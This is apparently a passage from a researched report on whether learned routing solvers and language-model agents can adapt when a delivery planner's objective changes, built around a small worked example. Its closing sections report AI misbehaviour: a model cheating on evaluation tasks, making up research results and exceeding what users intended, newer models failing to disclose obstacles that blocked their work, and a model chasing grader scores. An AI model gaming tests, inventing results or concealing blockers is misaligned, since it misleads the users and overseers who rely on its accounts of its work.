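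These models are also unusual in handling a new objective better than a changed environment. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as one trained for a fixed environment. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows the importance of that condition, using a grid whose cells could be rearranged so that almost any cell might lie next to any other. The models adapted to new rewards when the arrangement stayed the same, but their performance collapsed when training covered several arrangements. By contrast, most of the tests in the first section never changed the objective. A behavioural foundation model for one city might switch from speed to concealment quite well and then fail when a bridge closes.

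A model trained across several environments, without information about which one it is in, learns an average policy for all of them. Grigsby and colleagues added a component that estimates the current environment from recent experience. They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot that copied recorded movements under varying wind and gravity. In ordinary conditions, the joint-position error was 117.2 for a model trained without these variations and 132.7 for one trained with them. Adding the component reduced the second figure to 121.5. In conditions outside the training range, the error of the model trained without variations rose to 194.7, compared with 145.9 for the model with the component.

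They then built a hybrid, MetaBFM, that also learns from whatever rewards are available during training. They trained a simulated walking robot on 10,000 variations of its body and the ground, rewarding it only for walking forwards. When the objective changed to walking backwards or crouching, a standard agent that had learned to follow rewards did not respond to the new reward. MetaBFM kept improving over repeated attempts by using the rewards it received to refine its estimate of the objective. In a separate navigation test, this refinement took more than 20 attempts, which would likely be too many trips for the dispatcher's firm.

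MetaBFM was tested on a harder benchmark, in which a robot arm trained on 45 tabletop tasks. It matched a conventional agent on those tasks but failed on five held-out ones. It did adapt to a simple new reward for reaching hidden positions, in all 50 settings, when it had visited those positions while exploring. A new objective seems much easier when it calls for familiar movements in a new order. The dispatcher's case is probably like this, since avoiding observers requires only ordinary driving on ordinary roads.

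*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) traces research from successor features through forward-backward representations to the control of humanoid robots. None of the experiments above involves a road network. They show that a learned policy need not be tied to one objective, but not how well the methods would work on a map with millions of roads, where a few watched junctions could decide the result.

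### Routing solvers trained on many problems

Researchers working on neural routing solvers have taken a more practical approach, training a single network on many versions of the delivery problem. In *Chain-of-Context Learning*, Gui, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 16 variants with different combinations of four complications: time windows, limits on route length, goods to collect as well as deliver, and vans that need not return to the depot. As the network plans, it updates its summary of each customer as the van's load and the time change.

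On new problems from these 16 variants, the best version's routes were 0.4 to 3.5 per cent longer than those of a strong conventional solver. It took at most 27 seconds to solve 1,000 problems, while the conventional solver took 10 to 21 minutes. Gui and colleagues then tested 32 more variants that had several depots, a freer mix of deliveries and collections, or both. Neither complication had appeared in training. The solvers they compared produced routes that were on average 22 to 47 per cent longer than the conventional solver's, and their own solver had the smallest gaps.

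New combinations of familiar complications cause much less trouble. *LaT* (2026), which uses a large language model to help train routing solvers, tested them on ten variants whose combinations were absent from training. Its better version had an average gap of 5.07 per cent, compared with 5.49 per cent for the same network without the new training method. The two studies used different test problems, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference between roughly 5 per cent and at least 22 per cent is large. A likely reason is that the network in Gui and colleagues' study has an input for each of the four familiar complications but none for the two new ones. As with the program that stored only minutes, the user had no way to tell the network what had changed.

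*SPACE* (2026) similarly criticises this whole family of solvers for being limited to the constraints their designers listed. It credits URS, the solver that had gaps of up to 48 per cent on unfamiliar variants, with covering more than 100 variants by describing problems in a common format instead of listing them. *Vehicle-as-Prompt* (2026) reports stable results on unfamiliar problems with mixed vehicle fleets. Engineers can fine-tune a solver when its zero-shot results are poor, but *Enhancing Cross-Problem Vehicle Routing via Federated Learning* (2026) finds that fine-tuning unified solvers on a new variant still has limited success.

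In this literature, "zero-shot" usually refers to solving problems with new constraints. Gui and colleagues' solver is rewarded for minimising total route length in every variant, so the objective stays the same even in the 32 unfamiliar ones. A solver could therefore do well on all 48 variants and still be unable to minimise exposure to detection.

A designer can let the objective vary by making preference weights an input and drawing different weights for each training problem. RideSkill, the ride-sharing system that takes its objective as an input, follows the same general idea. Suppose a delivery solver trains on minutes plus $k$ times exposure, with values of $k$ from 0 to 150. If $k = 50$ never came up in training, a firm that asks for it is requesting a new mixture of two known objectives, time and exposure. That value is still within the training range, and Alegre and colleagues'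 results suggest that a fairly small number of well-chosen weights could cover the whole range. Low fuel use would be a new objective, because the network has no input for fuel and no value of $k$ represents it.

Whether a change counts as a new mixture or a new objective therefore depends on what the designers measured. The easiest precaution is to choose a solver that accepts a table of penalties for travel between stops and train it on many kinds of table, which leaves room for penalties that nobody has named yet.

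For a round of 100 deliveries, a planner could fill such a table with exposures by running 101 ordinary searches, one from each stop and one from the depot, which would take a few minutes even on a map of Europe. Exposures add up over successive legs like distances, so the learned solver only has to order the stops. However, *SPACE* reports that many multi-task solvers struggle with tables in which the journeys out and back have different values, and one-way streets alone would make such differences common. The solver in *SPACE* handles both kinds of table with a single network, but the planner would still need to turn the firm's new objective into numbers.

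## Language models that rewrite the objective

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, and it can write and edit programs from requests in ordinary language. It could therefore turn the firm's new objective into numbers, a job that learned routing solvers leave to someone else. The dispatcher would describe what a good route now is, and the model would rewrite the planner's cost function and run the search. Nobody would have to retrain a policy or anticipate the objective years ahead.

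*Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (Xiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on this idea by the language model's role. A modeller turns a written request into constraints and code. A designer writes heuristics (rules of thumb for building good routes) or the routes themselves. A coordinator calls other tools, which may include neural solvers.

### Six steps on a small delivery network

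Suppose a van leaves its depot, visits a clinic, a garage and a hotel, and returns. These invented figures describe the fastest road between each pair of places, in either direction.

| Leg | Minutes | Risk of a sighting |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to clinic | 9 | 0.32 |
| Depot to garage | 14 | 0.05 |
| Depot to hotel | 12 | 0.60 |
| Clinic to garage | 8 | 0.01 |
| Garage to hotel | 7 | 0.32 |
| Clinic to hotel | 16 | 0.05 |

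With three stops, there are only three loops to choose from, ignoring direction:

| Order of stops | Minutes | Expected sightings | Chance of any sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, garage, hotel | 36 | 1.25 | 82% |
| Clinic, hotel, garage | 46 | 0.74 | 58% |
| Garage, clinic, hotel | 50 | 0.71 | 64% |

The old program returns the 36-minute loop. The dispatcher asks a language model to "keep the van out of sight as much as possible".

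The language model has to interpret this before it can write the program. If the dispatcher wants as few sightings as possible, the program should minimise the sum of the raw risks, and the 50-minute loop is the best route. If a single sighting would spoil the job, it should minimise the chance of any sighting, and the 46-minute loop is best. Either program would run without errors and find the minimum of its own formula, so no software test would show that the language model had picked the wrong meaning.

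If the model correctly chooses to minimize the chance of being seen at all, it then needs a quantity that adds up along the route, so it has to convert each risk to exposure using standard mathematics. It also has to decide whether travel time still matters, which the user didn't specify.

The new objective also needs data. Suppose the firm's file has no risk figure for the road from the depot to the hotel, and the program treats the blank as zero. It then returns the 50-minute loop and reports an 11 per cent chance of a sighting, when the true chance is 64 per cent. Any value below about 0.53 gives the same loop, including 0.15, the average of the other five risks. The dispatcher would be better off if the program stopped and reported the missing figure.

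A language model that writes a new solver can still depend on tools built for the old objective. The figures above describe the fastest road for each leg because they came from the firm's old routing service. Suppose there is also a side road from the depot to the hotel that takes 18 minutes and has a risk of 0.10. Visiting the garage, clinic and hotel in that order and returning by the side road would carry only a 20 per cent chance of a sighting. But suppose the language model rewrites only the program that orders the stops, and that program calls the old service for the roads between them. It will not find the side road, because the old service still minimises travel time.

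Running the program is easy with three stops. With a hundred, no computer could list every possible order of the stops, and an inefficient program may run out of time and return a poor route.

The last step is to check the result. Suppose the language model avoided all these mistakes and returned the loop with the 20 per cent chance of a sighting. On that loop the van reaches the clinic after 22 minutes, but the clinic needs its medicines within 20. Nobody had written this limit down, because the old program's route happened to go to the clinic first and got there in 9 minutes. If the limit is strict, the best available loop has a 58 per cent chance of a sighting. A dispatcher who saw both figures might ask the clinic whether it could wait two more minutes.

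### Code that runs and formulations that are correct

Several benchmarks test whether language models can turn written problems into optimisation programs. NL4Opt, for example, has 1,101 word problems, and IndustryOR has 100 problems from real operations. According to *ConstraintBench* (2026), these and similar benchmarks all score answers the same way. The language model writes solver code, the tester runs it, and the answer counts as correct if the program's final total matches a known value.

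This catches code that crashes and many, but not all, wrong formulations. Suppose the delivery van holds 30 parcels and the test problem has 20. A program that omits the van's capacity limit still gets the right total. On a day with 40 parcels, the same program would send out one overloaded van. *OptiMind* (2025), which uses the same kind of scoring, describes a matching total as a proxy for a correct formulation.

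*OptiMind* trained small language models for this work and compared them with GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B and SIRL-Gurobi32B. Each model wrote a Python program for the commercial solver Gurobi, and the researchers scored both the first attempt and the result after five rounds of correction using the solver's feedback. Such feedback helps with the later steps in the delivery example because a solver can report a syntax error or a set of rules that no route can satisfy, though it can't detect that the program differs from what the dispatcher meant.

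The benchmarks contain errors too. For *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025), 11 experts examined the problems in existing benchmarks, and at least three of them checked each error. They found relatively high error rates, with contradictory problem descriptions, missing limits and wrong answers. Because of such errors, a low score may understate what a language model can do, and *OptiMind* used cleaned versions of its benchmarks. Most of the problems the experts examined were also simple, so a high score may be a poor guide to how a model would handle a real delivery round.

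*Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) separately scores errors in a formulation's variables, constraints and objective. This suits the dispatcher's problem better than a single total, because a program could list every stop, respect every capacity and still minimise travel time instead of the risk of detection. Separate scores would show that the error was in the objective.

Most word problems also include the numbers, so the language model skips the step that is hardest for the dispatcher. *NLData2Opt* (2026) restores part of that step. It adapts two earlier benchmarks, one with 269 textbook problems and one with 647 easier ones, so that the model has to derive or predict some of the numbers from data. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, along with four open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B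 and Mistral-Large. The smaller models scored zero because their programs didn't run, and the stronger ones scored at most 0.77.

All of those models are older than the leading models of December 2026, so the 0.77 figure is probably out of date. The benchmark still shows what makes the task hard. But its data contain what the language model needs, whereas a firm that has never recorded a detection has no data from which to predict one.

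A correct formulation can also be too slow to use. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) built 561 tasks, each with a conventional program and an expert's more efficient one. Among correct programs of comparable size that had fewer variables and constraints than the reference, 57 per cent still took longer to solve.

### Agents that write routing solvers

In this literature, an agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools and checking intermediate results. In *An Agentic Framework with LLMs for Solving Complex Vehicle Routing Problems*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) built four kinds of agent on GPT-4.1. One kind writes, another judges the result, a third revises it, and a fourth diagnoses errors when the code runs. Starting from a data file, the agents write a description of the problem, including its constraints and objective, and then a complete solver,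 one function at a time. The solver builds a first set of routes, repeatedly removes some customers and reinserts them to improve the routes, and checks each result against the constraints.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system, called AFL, on 60 kinds of routing problem. On 16 standard kinds with 100 customers, after 10,000 rounds of improvement, its routes were between 0.7 and 7.5 per cent longer than those of the conventional solver PyVRP. On eight kinds with electric vans, for which no advanced solver was directly available, AFL beat ant colony optimisation, a general-purpose search method. Writing these solvers by hand takes considerable expertise, so AFL saves a lot of skilled work.

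They also compared AFL with two earlier systems on 17 kinds of problem. AFL's code ran without errors and produced feasible routes for all 17. DRoC, which writes code that calls an existing solver, succeeded on three, and SGE only on the single-tour problem. The published success rates of 100, 17.6 and 5.9 per cent are these counts as percentages, so they measure how many kinds of problem each system covers, not how often its code fails on a problem it can handle.

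"Feasible" means only that a route obeys the rules. All three loops in the delivery network are feasible, including the one with an 82 per cent chance of a sighting. Because AFL's agents write both the solver and the function that checks its routes from one description, a mistake in the description can end up in both. Without the judging and revising agents, the system frequently produced wrong descriptions and invalid code, but with both agents, the accuracy of the descriptions was close to 100 per cent.

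That accuracy measures agreement with the data file, which is a problem for the dispatcher. The standard file format has fields for details such as vehicle capacity, delivery windows and battery size. A user who no longer cares about distance has no obvious place to say so, except perhaps an optional comment line. If the agents' description conflicts with the file, they correct the description. This is sensible for a benchmark, but the dispatcher's file may be what is out of date. AFL's 60 kinds of problem mostly differ in their constraints, so its results are better evidence about new constraints than about new objectives.

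The same caution applies to *ARS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which combines a general search program with a language model that writes the code for each problem's constraints. Its benchmark, RoutBench, has 1,000 kinds of routing problem built from 24 attributes. A dispatcher could use this approach by restating the new objective as a constraint, such as a chance of detection of at most 60 per cent. On the delivery network, that constraint would exclude two of the three original loops and leave the right one, but the firm would have to know which limit to set.

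*Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLM Agents for Complex Vehicle Routing Problems* (2026) distinguishes systems that write out a mathematical formulation before the program from systems that go straight to code. The formulation is useful when the objective changes because an engineer can see from one line of mathematics whether the program adds up raw risks or exposures, which is much harder to spot in several hundred lines of code.

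### Language models that design heuristics

Other systems use a language model to improve one component of a solver, such as the rule for choosing the next stop. In ReEvo, a well-known example, the language model proposes many versions of the rule, a program scores them on sample problems, and the language model varies and combines the best. Zhang and colleagues compared ReEvo's published results with AFL's on standard collections of single-tour and delivery problems. The figures show how much longer each system's routes were than the best known routes.

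| Problem and number of customers | ReEvo | AFL |
|---|---|---|
| Single tour, 50 to 200 | 5.18% | 1.28% |
| Single tour, 200 to 500 | 9.13% | 2.68% |
| Single tour, 500 to 1,000 | 14.78% | 2.98% |
| Deliveries, 100 to 200 | 8.77% | 1.93% |
| Deliveries, 200 to 500 | 14.88% | 5.20% |
| Deliveries, 500 to 1,000 | 19.81% | 6.66% |

A heuristic chosen in this way carries its old objective much as a trained policy does, because the search kept the versions that produced short routes. But the heuristic is readable code, so an engineer may be able to change the objective directly. If the rule is "go to the nearest stop not yet visited", the engineer can replace the distances with exposures, and the van will go to the unvisited stop with the least exposed road leading to it. The result may be poor if the rule contains constants that the search tuned for kilometres. In that case, the firm can repeat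 the search with exposure as the score, provided it has exposure figures for the sample problems.

### A trial in tactical planning

Military planners face all six steps at once, usually with incomplete data. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (December 2025), Schroder, Raskin and colleagues reported an attempt to automate the step of the US military's decision-making process in which battalion staff develop possible courses of action. They used Palantir's commercial platform AIP with a model fine-tuned on operational manuals and other military documents. Senior military professionals wrote realistic scenarios for the test.

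The system showed potential for producing effective plans in specific scenarios, but it misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent outputs and had trouble connecting with other systems. Its most notable weakness was handling visual graphics. Schroder and colleagues recommend caution, more specialised training and better use of visual data.

The study is weak evidence about what current models can do with a planner, because it tested one platform at one date, and developing a course of action is a much broader task than changing a route's cost function. But its findings match specific steps in the delivery example. A system that misinterprets the data can assign the wrong risk to a road. Inconsistent outputs would be a particular nuisance for the dispatcher, who might type the same request two days in a row and get a route that minimizes the expected number of sightings on the first day and one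 that minimizes the chance of any sighting on the second.

### What leading models can do in December 2026

As of December 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though their abilities are hard to measure exactly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on over 100 coding tasks earlier in the year. METR estimated how long a task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long people need for it. The estimate was 11.3 hours if runs where the model broke the rules counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

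Even the lower figure is far above what the dispatcher needs. Converting risks to exposures, replacing a cost column, rebuilding the shortcuts and adding a field to the interface would take a competent engineer hours. Altering a cost function is therefore well within the ability of current models, and earlier studies in which language models failed to write code that runs are weak evidence about them.

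Models are less dependable at finding the right figures. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports results from AA-AnalystAgent, a test in which a model must find and use the right numbers in real spreadsheets and reports. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5 per cent of the questions. A model that was right 91 per cent of the time on every question would score about the same ($0.91^5 \approx 0.62$). If it picked out each of the six risks in the delivery network that reliably, it would get all six right only 57 per cent of the time. This is a rough guide, because real questions vary in difficulty, but it shows how small error rates add up when a route depends on many figures.

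When a figure is missing, it matters whether the model reports it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this problem, called "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

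This is the blank in the delivery network's risk file. The old program's output didn't cover visibility, so a dispatcher had no reason to rely on it for that. If a language model fills the blank without flagging it, the dispatcher gets a route labelled as the least visible, with an 11 per cent chance of a sighting.

A model can also invent a result. Transformer reports that OpenAI's examples of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol included making up research results. An invented risk figure would be harder to catch than a blank, because it would look like the other five figures.

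### Whether the brittleness disappears or moves

One view is that general-purpose models make this kind of brittleness obsolete. The dispatcher's old program failed because the user could not change its objective. A user can give a language model a new objective in a sentence, and the model may respond with questions about it. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and adopts new requirements partway through a task without dropping earlier ones.

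A small test in TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT* supports this. The reviewer asked for five dinners within a budget of $65, with several other conditions, and then added that Wednesday's meal had to be portable and eaten cold. GPT-6.2 adapted that meal and kept the rest of the plan, although the reviewer hadn't repeated the original conditions. This was only one trial, on a task where small mistakes matter little. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 followed the instructions in 78.1 per cent of particularly challenging prompts, up from 62.5 per cent for GPT-6.

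The opposing view is that the brittleness moves to the wording of the request and the tools the model calls. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at pursuing whatever an automated grader would score highly. According to Transformer, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol interpreted instructions too permissively. In about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from the company's employees, it did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

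For the dispatcher, the first view is right about the code. A current model should be able to rebuild the planner the same day if the risk figures exist and the request includes the goal and the clinic's deadline. The remaining failures on the delivery network are those the second view predicts: an ambiguous phrase, a blank in a file, an old service that returns only fast roads, and a deadline nobody wrote down.

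The change is an improvement, because a badly worded request is much easier to correct than a trained policy. Once the dispatcher notices that the program is minimising expected sightings, they can fix the request by adding a sentence. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, needed a million solved problems to fix how their solver handled van capacity.

However, a mistake in the objective may be harder to notice than it was with the old program, which had one objective that everyone in the office could learn. A language model may write a new formula for each request, so two dispatchers who phrase the same job differently can get different routes without knowing why. A firm could reduce this problem by agreeing on the wording once and saving the resulting formula, much as CSET recommends that commanders set criteria before they use a system.

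The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often models ask questions before making assumptions. On the delivery network, a model would have needed to ask only whether one sighting is as bad as several and whether any stop has a deadline. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra waits for an answer on consequential decisions but otherwise proceeds with sensible assumptions if the user doesn't reply. The model would have to judge whether the clinic's deadline counts as consequential without knowing that the deadline exists.

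The benchmarks above don't measure this well, since they mostly supply a complete problem and vary its rules or data. A more direct test would keep the map fixed, change the objective in ordinary words, and leave a risk figure or deadline out of some requests. Testers would count how often each model returned the right route, requested the missing information, or assumed a value without saying so.
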